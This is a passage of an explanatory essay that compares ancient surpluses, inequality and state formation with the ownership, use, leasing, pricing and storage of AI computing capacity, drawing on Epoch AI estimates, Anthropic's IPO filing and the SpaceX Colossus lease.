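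This keeps most of the surplus theory but drops its first step. Storage may not be the whole explanation, though. Leading families on the coast also owned the best fishing places and passed them on, so control of a scarce asset could have produced the same ranks. Stocker and Xiao point out that the region never developed a state despite its extraordinary salmon runs, and most chiefs had little authority beyond their own village.

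The Calusa of south-west Florida also lived on fish and shellfish. Spaniards who visited in 1566 described a king who received tribute from dozens of towns and whose house could hold 2,000 people. On the king's island, archaeologists have found large enclosures of shell and sediment, built between about 1300 and 1400 CE, which probably held live fish until people needed them.

The Calusa fit the storage theory less well than the salmon fishers do. Their waters provided fish for much of the year, so they needed a large store less. The first version of the king's house also appears to be about three centuries older than the enclosures, so rulers may already have been powerful when they organised the storage. But smoked fish leaves little trace, so the Calusa could have had earlier stores that nobody has found.

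### Large settlements without evident rulers

Çatalhöyük was a dense cluster of similar houses from about 7100 to 6000 BCE, and families stored grain in their own homes. Excavators have found no palace or public storehouse. Older estimates of its population run from 3,500 to 8,000, but Ian Kuijt and Arkadiusz Marciniak argued in 2024 that people lived in only some of the houses at any one time and that 600 to 800 is more likely. If so, it was a large village, and its lack of rulers needs no special explanation.

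The Trypillia settlements, north of the Black Sea, were much larger. Heldring mentions sites from before Uruk's rise with as many as a thousand houses, where archaeologists have found no sign of a central administration, communal stores or fortifications. Some archaeologists think more than 10,000 people lived at the biggest sites, while others think many came only for part of the year.

A few buildings there are much larger than the houses, and Robert Hofmann and colleagues interpret them as meeting halls, some for a neighbourhood and others for the whole settlement. They suggest that decisions gradually moved from the other halls to the main one, and that this contributed to the end of the settlements. If so, the people of Trypillia did have a government, and many of them left when it became more centralised.

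The cities of the Indus valley, at their height between about 2600 and 1900 BCE, are the hardest case for the theory that cities need kings. Archaeologists have found no royal tombs, undisputed palaces or monuments to individuals there. But the cities had planned streets, covered drains and a standard set of weights used over hundreds of kilometres, so somebody was coordinating a great deal. Some archaeologists think that groups of merchants, landowners or priests ruled and displayed their rank in ways that have not survived. Nobody can read the Indus script, so no text can settle the question.

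*The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) compared the governments of 31 past societies, some at more than one date. Each received an autocracy score based on 27 indicators, such as whether the largest elite house was more than five times the size of an average one and whether ordinary people had somewhere to assemble. Population was at best weakly related to the score. The strongest predictor was how the government was funded. Rulers who drew on external resources, such as income from war or from trade they controlled, tended to be more autocratic than those who depended on taxing their own people.

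The indicators share a weakness with the evidence from the Indus, since a ruler who built no palace and put up no statues would get a low score. But the sample also includes societies with written records, so the finding that population has a weak effect is not based on architecture alone.

### Levelling in the Carpathian Basin

A *levelling mechanism* is a custom or institution that stops wealth or authority from accumulating. For example, the Ju/'hoansi foragers of the Kalahari belittle the meat that a successful hunter brings home, to keep him from thinking of himself as a chief.

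*Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin*, published in *Science Advances* in 2025, looked for similar practices among farmers in and around what is now Hungary. According to ScienceBlog's *How Ancient Europeans Kept Inequality in Check for 5,000 Years*, the researchers examined 110 sites from 6000 to 1000 BCE and found that inequality between houses stayed about the same, with a low average Gini of 0.21. Ploughs, long-distance trade and large fortified settlements all appeared during that time, but none led to a lasting rise in inequality. Graves were more unequal than houses, but the differences varied from cemetery to cemetery and did not develop into a regional pattern.

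The researchers suggest that three practices kept wealth from building up. Families buried valuable goods with the dead, so heirs did not receive them. Villages split when tensions rose, which would explain why later settlements did not last as long. Communities also spent spare labour on huge ditches and enclosures that everyone could use.

Each kind of evidence has another possible reading. A rich burial can advertise the family that provided it, and a chief can order people to dig a ditch. The researchers also note that land was rarely scarce enough to fight over. Abundant land alone could explain the equal houses, as it seems to have done at labour-limited sites elsewhere. It also made splitting up possible, and villagers who could find new fields a day's walk away did not need a rule against powerful neighbours.

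### Choosing among arrangements

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argued in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) that people have often known about hierarchy and rejected it, or accepted it only for a time. In their view, the important freedoms were to move away, to disobey and to reorganise society, and the puzzle is how so many people lost them.

Much of their evidence concerns societies that changed with the seasons. Heldring retells the case of peoples of the North American Plains, who gathered for the great buffalo hunts and appointed police. These men could whip anyone who hunted out of turn, destroy his property and even kill him if he resisted. When the hunt ended, the camp broke up and the police lost their authority. Many South American peoples gave a war chief real power only while the fighting lasted. Carneiro built his later theory on the same kind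 of leader, and how often people went to war may explain why some of these leaders kept their power and others lost it.

Graeber and Wengrow also discuss northern California, where people who stored acorns lived not far from the slave-owning salmon fishers but mostly kept no slaves. They see this as a deliberate rejection of the neighbours' way of life. Other researchers attribute it to the food, because acorns need hours of pounding and leaching before anyone can eat them, so raiders gain much less from stored acorns than from dried fish. Both explanations fit what we know.

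The historian Walter Scheidel accepts that early societies were varied but objects that Graeber and Wengrow neglect material conditions. Choice can explain why one people had chiefs and the next did not, but it doesn't explain why farming populations in so many separate regions ended up under states. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah questioned their readings of ancient cities, where rulers may have existed without leaving evidence. Some of Graeber and Wengrow's best cases are also recent. Plains peoples hunted buffalo on horses that Europeans had brought to the continent, so their police are doubtful evidence of how people governed themselves before farming.

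### How often early polities collapsed

Heldring tested whether societies climb from one level of government to the next. He followed 143 early polities from the Seshat databank through 156 successors and classed their centralisation as low (little or no central government), middle (a loose or nominal central government) or high (a confederated or unitary state).

| Level of the polity | Successor low, or polity vanished | Successor middle | Successor high |
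|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64.5% | 9.9% | 25.5% |
| Middle | 50.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| High | 38.3% | 11.7% | 50.0% |

A middle-level polity was as likely to fall to the low level or disappear as to stay where it was or rise. A high-level polity was as likely to lose its position as to keep it. Heldring also writes that middle-level polities were about six times more likely to disappear than to advance, but his table does not support such a large gap.

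Some of the decline may result from Heldring's method. He followed each polity until the databank listed no successor, so every line ends in a disappearance. With 143 starting points and 156 successors, those endings would make up nearly half of all outcomes if each polity had at most one successor. He also left out large empires, some of which had grown by absorbing smaller polities.

He then asked whether societies copied centralised neighbours. Polities with a centralised state within 1,500 kilometres had much the same mix of lower and middle levels as those without one. He takes this as a sign that many knew of stronger government and declined it. But 1,500 kilometres is roughly the distance from London to Rome, and many people may have known nothing about a state so far away. Societies close to a state may also have stayed small because it raided them.

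The table counts against any theory in which a society that reaches one level will probably stay there or move up. It is still compatible with the long-run spread of states, because a kingdom that conquers three neighbours adds three disappearances to the record while bringing more people under its rule.

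## Who owns AI computing capacity and what counts as a surplus of it

Inequality among farmers depended less on the size of the harvest than on who owned scarce resources such as land, plough oxen or trading canoes. For AI developers, the scarce resource is compute. The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it, and usually neither company made it, so the degree of concentration depends on whether we count owners, users or makers.

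### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that the five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Google's share of the world total at about a quarter and Meta's at about a tenth, leaving about 36 per cent for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together. Google owns the most because it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and uses them in very large numbers.

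The shares are measured in H100-equivalents. Each chip is rated by the maximum number of 8-bit calculations it can do per second, divided by the same figure for Nvidia's H100. The H100 can do 1,979 trillion and Amazon's Trainium2 can do 1,299 trillion, so a Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of an H100. The conversion ignores memory, so it works best for training, where calculation speed is usually the limit, and less well for inference, where a chip may spend much of its time waiting for data.

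No company publishes a full list of its AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many each maker has sold, mostly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia has told investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI compares financial analysts' estimates of each company's share of that revenue with what the company spends on buildings and equipment. Analysts put Meta at about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024. Keeping that figure for 2025 would have meant that Nvidia chips were a shrinking part of Meta's investment while the company was rushing into AI, so Epoch AI raised it to about 13 per cent.

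The five hyperscalers buy only a little over half of Nvidia's chips. Their estimated share of all compute is larger mainly because the estimate counts every TPU as Google's and every Trainium as Amazon's. That assumption is getting weaker, since Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs, planned to sell some TPUs to outside customers. The analysts' figures also date mostly from 2024 and early 2025, the count leaves out chips smuggled into China, and nobody has a full breakdown of who owns the remaining 29 per cent. These problems could change one company's share by several points, but the five companies would probably still own most of the world's compute.

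It is less clear whether their share is still rising. The published series stops at the end of 2025 because the figures for early 2026 were not final. Nvidia told investors that its sales to customers outside the top five grew faster than its sales to the hyperscalers in the quarter ending in January 2026.

### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025, whoever owned it.

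| Developer | Best estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are their parent companies' AI laboratories. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which Elon Musk's SpaceX now owns. The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been the largest user.

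In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the five together probably used less than half of the world's compute. Their share depends on how many chips were running. Makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running, and if they take six, only about 12 million were. The September estimates add up to 6.1 million, which is 38 per cent of the larger number and 51 per cent of the smaller. Three months seems more likely, since CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that it needed about that long, and by the end of the year it needed only weeks. However, Nvidia may record a sale before the chips reach the buyer, which would lengthen the delay between sale and use.

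The rest of the compute probably goes to smaller developers, models that anyone can download, and systems such as those that choose advertisements and posts on Instagram. OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of the running compute, much less than the share Google owns, though the leading developers have been growing faster than the industry.

The estimates vary in quality. The estimate for OpenAI is the best because the company disclosed how much electrical power its computers could draw, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that power into chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling at the time. It also estimates chip numbers from spending. At the end of 2024, for example, Anthropic was spending about $3.58 billion a year on cloud compute. Renting one H100-equivalent cost about $1.95 an hour, or $17,100 a year, so Anthropic's spending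 would have rented about 209,000 of them. For OpenAI in 2025, the same method gives 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million calculated from power.

Anthropic's figure for 2025 is less reliable, since it starts from a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for its own investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much on cloud compute that year as OpenAI did. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less because it used many Amazon and Google chips. There is some independent support for a large figure, since an Amazon campus in Indiana built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

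It is unclear which chips to count for DeepMind and Meta. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's own models. Meta divides its chips between its laboratory and its advertising systems. The count for OpenAI leaves out the computers on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, and including them could raise the count by up to a quarter. The count for Anthropic includes the equivalent computers because Anthropic pays for them.

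### Who makes them

Production is more concentrated than ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about two thirds of the total. Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei designed most of the rest. All of these companies except Huawei depend mainly on Taiwan's TSMC to manufacture their most advanced chips. The fast memory beside the processor comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

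A chipmaker can favour some buyers while chips are scarce, but after a sale the buyer decides what to run on them. Nvidia therefore has more influence over who gets next year's compute than over how this year's is used. Google is the only company that ranks near the top in designing, owning and using chips.

### What would count as a surplus

Stored grain was a surplus because nobody had to eat it yet. AI computing capacity has no obvious equivalent, because little of it seems to sit idle. Supply was so tight in early 2026 that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent.

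A more useful definition of a *compute surplus* is the capacity left after serving current users. Serving users brings in the money that keeps a developer going, much as farming kept farmers alive. The developer can use the surplus for research, as a village could use spare grain to feed a potter or a priest.

By this definition, OpenAI had a very large surplus. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 the company split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research, which includes training. Half of its fleet at the end of that year would be about 870,000 H100-equivalents. Under the farming formula, a society could free the same share of its households, half, from farming if each farming household grew twice what it needed.

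Research took more than half of OpenAI's compute in 2024, so the surplus later shrank as a share of the total, but it grew in size. Even if all of the roughly 386,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2024 had gone to research, the half of its compute that went to research a year later would have been more than twice as large. The surplus would be larger still if only paying customers counted as users, since many of OpenAI's roughly one billion users pay nothing.

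Anthropic's figures come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before they first sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, or about 27 per cent of the compute bill.

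That is a share of spending, which may differ from the share of chips, because Anthropic pays very different prices for similar capacity. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that it spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Research's share of capacity was larger than its share of spending if the more expensive chips mostly served customers, and smaller if they mostly went to research.

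A stronger objection is that some of this research is upkeep, like the seed a farmer keeps for next year. A developer that stopped training new models would lose customers to rivals that continued. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its competitors if this fails. On that view, most of the research budget is a cost of staying in business.

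Pearson's objection to the idea of a natural surplus also applies to AI computing capacity, because no accounting rule can separate the research a developer must do from the research it chooses to do. The definition therefore gives an upper limit on the surplus.

Research compute is still a useful measure of a developer's power, even if the developer needs it to compete. A king who needed soldiers to hold off other kings could still send them elsewhere. Similarly, the developer chooses which models to train with its research compute and could move some of it to other work, within the limits of its contracts.

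### Whose money pays for it

Some surplus compute is paid for out of current income, much as the surplus that Childe's priests stored came from what their farmers grew. Anthropic took in about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than enough to pay for all its compute, including compute for research, although its other costs left a small operating loss. The third quarter was tighter, with compute taking 58 per cent of revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). The company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, but it would have made a profit without a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations that cost it no cash in the period.

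Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors, so their money had paid for little of its past compute but could pay for much of its future compute. Suppliers are also taking on some of the risk. Broadcom agreed to backstop a $63 billion chip deal for Anthropic, so it would bear some of the cost if the expected payments did not come.

Even the richest owners use outside money. Hyperscalers now spend most of their operating profits on data centres and equipment, according to Epoch AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google announced plans to raise $80 billion to help pay for its AI expansion.

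The word *surplus* is less exact when investors pay for computing capacity. A developer can have surplus capacity, meaning chips that serve no current user, without having earned more than it spent. Such capacity is more like grain borrowed against future harvests than grain left over from the last one. Its size depends on what investors expect AI to earn as well as what it earns now, and it could shrink quickly if they changed their minds. Investors also want a return, whereas nobody had to repay the farmers who fed Sargon's 5,400 men.

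Investors seem likely to keep funding AI compute for now. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) uses Anthropic as a case study and concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

### Landlords and tenants

The essayist vizierprime likened compute to a landed estate whose owner collects rent, and Anthropic's contracts show how well the comparison fits. By early November 2026 the company had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that about $448 billion of this falls due before the end of 2030. That averages roughly $105 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate is $68 billion a year. The company can pay only if it grows a great deal or raises more money.

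Anthropic owes much of the rent for its computing capacity even if it uses little of it, but its customers can often cut their spending with little or no notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. A farmer who pays a fixed rent faces a similar risk because the landlord collects the same amount after a bad harvest as after a good one. A sharecropper gives the landlord part of the crop instead, so they share the risk. Anthropic has tried to pass on some of its risk by offering lower prices to customers who commit to a minimum for several years.

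The largest suppliers of computing capacity are unusual because they also compete with their customer. The table combines figures from several stages of the filing. Google's figure comes from the amended version that Rijo describes. SpaceX's comes from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Amazon's and Microsoft's come from *AI* (Parekh, 2026), which cites a draft that surfaced in October.

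| Landlord | Anthropic's cloud commitment | Other relations with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | Competitor, investor, customer |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Competitor |
| Amazon | About $110 billion | Competitor, investor, customer |
| Microsoft | About $31 billion | Competitor, investor, customer |

Anthropic warned in the filing that suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" over its own, and could learn things about its business that would help them compete. A cloud company could harm a customer without refusing service, by delivering new capacity late or keeping the best chips for its own models.

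Investing in Anthropic gives these companies little say in how it is run. The prospectus describes a class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, that carry no votes except where the law requires them. A single share that the founders control will carry 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. The companies therefore influence Anthropic mainly through their contracts. They can affect how much compute it gets, but Anthropic decides which models to train.

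Cloud companies also depend on the AI developers that rent their chips. If about half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 was Trainium2 chips, as Epoch AI thinks plausible, Anthropic was using about 58 per cent of Amazon's installed Trainium2 chips. Amazon would struggle to find another customer of that size. Amazon also recorded a gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, mainly because its Anthropic shares had risen in value, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The same newsletter reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. In such cases the investor gets some of its money back as rent, and its shares rise in value when the developer succeeds.

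Anthropic has tried to avoid relying on one landlord. It built software that distributes its work among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at different cloud companies. It has also begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which partners find the land and power and run the data centres. Anthropic will still mostly be a tenant, although headlines described this as Anthropic setting up its own data centres. Unlike Google or Amazon, these landlords don't sell competing models. Forlini puts Anthropic's rent at $125.2 billion over five years.

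A company can also quickly go from using its computing capacity to renting it out. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI was training its own models at two sites in Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, which together held about 550,000 H100-equivalents. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which held about 300,000 of them, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The chips did not move or change owner, but more than half of the compute that SpaceXAI had built for itself went to a competitor.

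## Storing, moving and seizing compute

When Anthropic took over Colossus 1, it acquired only the right to use the chips. A tax collector who took grain had to carry it off, and could then keep it for months.

To judge whether anyone can collect compute in a similar way, we need to treat compute-hours, chips and model weights separately. A *compute-hour* is one hour of use of one AI chip. The chip lasts for years, and a model's weights last as long as somebody keeps a copy.

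| | How long it keeps | How it moves | Can an owner hide it? | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain | Months or years | By cart or boat | In small amounts | Not after delivery |
| Compute-hour | Not at all | Over the internet | Not from the data-centre operator | Yes, by refusing the next hour |
| Chip | Years, while losing value | By plane or truck | In small numbers | Not after a sale |
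| Weights | Indefinitely | As a copied file | Easily | Not once someone has a copy |

### Hours that nobody can save

A chip that sits idle on Monday can't do two days' work on Tuesday. Anthropic initially agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, so leaving them all idle for an hour would have wasted about $1.7 million. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has warned SpaceX engineers that they can lose their jobs for wasting chips, because Anthropic and Google are paying billions to rent the same capacity.

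An owner can store the results of compute-hours by training a model or generating training data, but has to choose how to use the hours before knowing what will be needed. Stored grain could feed weavers or soldiers, whichever the ruler needed when the time came. The nearest equivalent for compute is to own extra chips and move them from research to other work in an emergency. A besieged ruler could live for a year on last year's harvest, but a developer that loses its chips has no stored computation to use.

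### What an older chip is worth

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it. Chips that cost $6 billion reduce annual profit by $1 billion if the cost is spread over six years, and by $2 billion if it is spread over three. In 2025 Google and Microsoft spread the cost of servers over up to six years, and Meta over five and a half. Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was advancing faster. Nebius, a smaller cloud company, used four years.

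The investor Michael Burry, who had bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argued in November 2025 that such depreciation periods were too long. He wrote that Nvidia's products had a cycle of two or three years, and estimated that the largest data-centre owners would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that four to six years matched how long customers used its chips, and that chips it had launched in 2020 were still heavily used.

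Rents in 2026 mostly support Nvidia so far. The H200, which Nvidia began shipping in 2024, rented for about $6.53 an hour in November 2026, according to figures that Parekh collected. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2024 was $1.95 an hour for one H100-equivalent. The two prices are not strictly comparable, since an H200 has more memory than an H100 and a customer as large as Anthropic pays less than the market rate. Still, the gap is so wide that rents on ageing chips almost certainly rose. There is also a market for used ones. Compute Exchange, a trading company, opened one for older Nvidia chips in July, as Kutler (2026) reported in *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?*

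All this happened during a shortage, when even old chips can be rented out. JPMorgan estimated in June that makers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, compared with 10.1 million in 2025. In November SpaceX was asking $10 to $12 an hour for one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and about $5 for an H200. If supply catches up with demand, the older chips will probably be the first to lose most of their rental value.

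Owners may keep their chips running even as rents fall. Colossus 1 has more than 300 megawatts of power for over 220,000 chips, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts each. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one chip costs about 14 cents an hour. An owner could therefore keep running an old chip long after it had stopped being a good investment, unless they needed the power for a newer one. Burry could be right about profits even if Nvidia is right about how long the chips keep working.

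### Weights keep, but they need chips

A model with a trillion weights, each taking up one byte, is one terabyte. It fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can copy it in a little over two hours. Frontier models are getting larger. According to the *S-1/A* prospectus it filed in June 2026, SpaceX expects its next models to reach several trillion weights, which would still fit on a few drives.

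Running the model is harder. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 13 of them to hold a trillion weights, and those chips can serve only a limited number of people at once. Someone who stole OpenAI's weights would have its latest model but would need far more chips to offer it to a billion people.

Weights also differ from grain in that a thief can copy them without taking the original. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta could not get the copies back. Outsiders can sometimes imitate a model without copying its weights, by training another model on its answers.

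A developer can therefore store its past work very cheaply, and losing a data centre need not destroy that work. But the developer must still rent or buy chips to use it.

### Land, oxen or grain?

Vizierprime's comparison of compute to a landed estate fits better than the comparison to grain in several ways. People use up grain, but a chip, like a field, helps produce other things for years. Its owner can use it or rent it out.

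Plough oxen resemble AI chips even more closely. A team of oxen was expensive to feed, and a chip needs electricity whenever it runs. Cloud companies rent out chips much as elite households in Mesopotamia lent oxen to sharecroppers.

Chips are harder to pass down than land or livestock. A family could keep a field for centuries and breed its cattle, but chips neither last that long nor reproduce. If a chip loses a third of its value each year, it retains only about 9 per cent after six years, so an owner who stops buying will soon have little left. A fortune in chips lasts only if the chips earn enough to pay for their replacements.

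The data-centre site is more like land. Buildings and grid connections last for decades, nobody can move them, and new ones take years to get. SpaceX told investors that chip manufacturing, data-centre infrastructure and power generation were the main limits on AI's growth. The company has an interest in this view because it sells data-centre capacity, but the shortage of power is real. Sites with power are more likely than any particular generation of chips to give the kind of lasting advantage that land did.

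Land and oxen are also better comparisons for how an owner gains power, because their owners could set terms for people who needed the land or animals to make a living. Whether owners of compute can do the same depends on how many other owners there are and how easily tenants can switch between them.

### A price contract is not a granary

In August 2026 the exchange operator CME Group announced two futures contracts based on the rental price of AI chips, one for Nvidia's H100 and one for the newer B200. A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date. According to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each covers 730 compute-hours, the number of hours in an average month, and the exchange planned to list contracts for 36 months ahead. A one-cent change in the hourly price changes the value of a contract by $7.30.

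Suppose a company expects to rent 100 H100s in March and buys 100 March contracts, covering 73,000 compute-hours, at $3.00 an hour. If the price rises to $3.60, the company pays $262,800 in rent but makes $43,800 on its contracts, so its net cost is $219,000, or $3.00 an hour. If the price falls to $2.40, it pays $175,200 in rent and loses $43,800 on the contracts, so its net cost is again $3.00 an hour. A cloud company worried about falling rents would sell contracts.

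The contract protects the company only to the extent that the index tracks the company's own rent. If the index rises to $3.60 but the company's supplier charges $3.90, the company ends up paying $3.30. The index may often track the company's rent poorly. Kutler quotes Ty Greenberg, a co-founder of a compliance company, who points out that compute has no single observable price. Prices vary with the chip, region, provider and length of commitment, and nobody has to report them publicly. Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, says that the index behind the CME contracts uses data from many smaller cloud companies and is hard to manipulate. DRW has invested in Silicon Data, which publishes the index.

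CME's compute contracts settle in cash, not computing time. Someone who holds Chicago wheat futures until they expire can receive wheat, but the holder of a compute contract in a severe shortage would receive money and might find no chips available.

Storage also links grain prices over time. If wheat for delivery in May costs much more than wheat today, traders buy it now, store it and sell it in May, which narrows the gap. Nobody can do that with compute-hours. For this reason, 杨 expects GPU compute futures to be priced markedly differently from ordinary commodity futures (*CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, an article on a Chinese financial news site).

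CME planned to start trading compute futures on 5 October, subject to review by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator. *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported that approval would not come in time, and CME missed the date. Its chief executive, Terry Duffy, had already complained about the long review because Kalshi, a prediction market, was offering a similar product, according to *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026). On 23 October he still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later", according to *CME on Track for Record Year* (Basar, 2026). *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported that by then the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its request for public comment, and that exchanges were still preparing to launch. The CFTC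 does not seem to have given approval in November.

### The Colossus lease

SpaceX's agreement to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic is the clearest case of a large block of compute passing from one developer to another. SpaceX had trouble using Colossus 1 itself. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX's engineers ran into delays sending data between Colossus 1 and the company's other data centres, and that the sites had different kinds of chips.

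Compute is also harder to combine than grain, though it is easy to divide. A thousand sacks of grain make as much bread whether they come from one farm or a thousand, but a thousand chips in separate places cannot train a large model together nearly as well as a thousand chips in one building.

The terms changed a great deal within six months.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
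| Total | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| When either side can first give notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |

The June figures come from SpaceX's prospectus, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the same price and notice period in May. That price works out to about $5.27 per compute-hour. The October figures come from Anthropic's own filing, which Cape Fear Advisors (2026) quotes in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. The two companies' accounts are consistent. SpaceX received about $1.68 billion a month from its largest customer in the third quarter, which is between the two prices in the table, as expected while it was still delivering chips. SpaceX does not name the customer, but Bloomberg reported that it is Anthropic.

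Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short notice period. The company explained in its prospectus that the arrangement let it earn money from the chips and still take them back for its own models. When the American securities regulator asked why it had not published the contracts, SpaceX replied that it could easily find other customers because frontier compute was scarce.

That claim was tested in November, when SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, told clients that SpaceX had cut its rents for small groups of Blackwell chips from $15 or more an hour to between $10 and $12. It also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX was offering them to new tenants at about 23 per cent below the market rate. An index by Ornn, another firm that tracks rents, showed H200 rents down 16 per cent from their recent peak.

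The H200 report is less certain than the lease terms because it comes from one research firm and neither company's filings confirm it. The dates are also hard to reconcile. SpaceX was reportedly offering the chips for early 2027, but under the October terms neither company could leave before early April. The H200s may fall under a separate, shorter agreement.

Even if the report is right, Anthropic is not leaving SpaceX. The 50,000 chips equal about 15 per cent of the number it was renting in June, and its total payments are still rising. Musk replied that SpaceX's average rent was going up. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that he said groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. That would be consistent with chips being difficult to combine, though the explanation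 comes from the head of the company renting them out.

The 90-day clause helps the landlord when chips are scarce, because the landlord can threaten to give notice and the tenant has to worry about where to go, but it helps the tenant in a glut, when the tenant can threaten to leave. A farmer who could move to untaxed hills had similar protection, which was worth more when the hills were green.

For now, SpaceX has the stronger position. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or carry a right to cancel. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027. SpaceX can give notice from January, so it could take its chips back before much of the capacity that might replace them exists, though it would lose its largest customer.

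### Stopping compute at a border

Governments can control chips at the border because so few companies make them. IAPS notes that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. IAPS puts the American share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5.

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, but in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. This was much like the tax that armed groups in eastern Congo took on coltan as it left the mine, because the government could collect at a point that every legal shipment had to pass.

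Illegal shipments avoid that point. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and costs several hundred thousand dollars, far more per kilogram than grain. In a case that American prosecutors announced in December 2025, smugglers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and shipped or tried to ship at least $160 million worth of chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range suggests that small batches of chips are hard to count.

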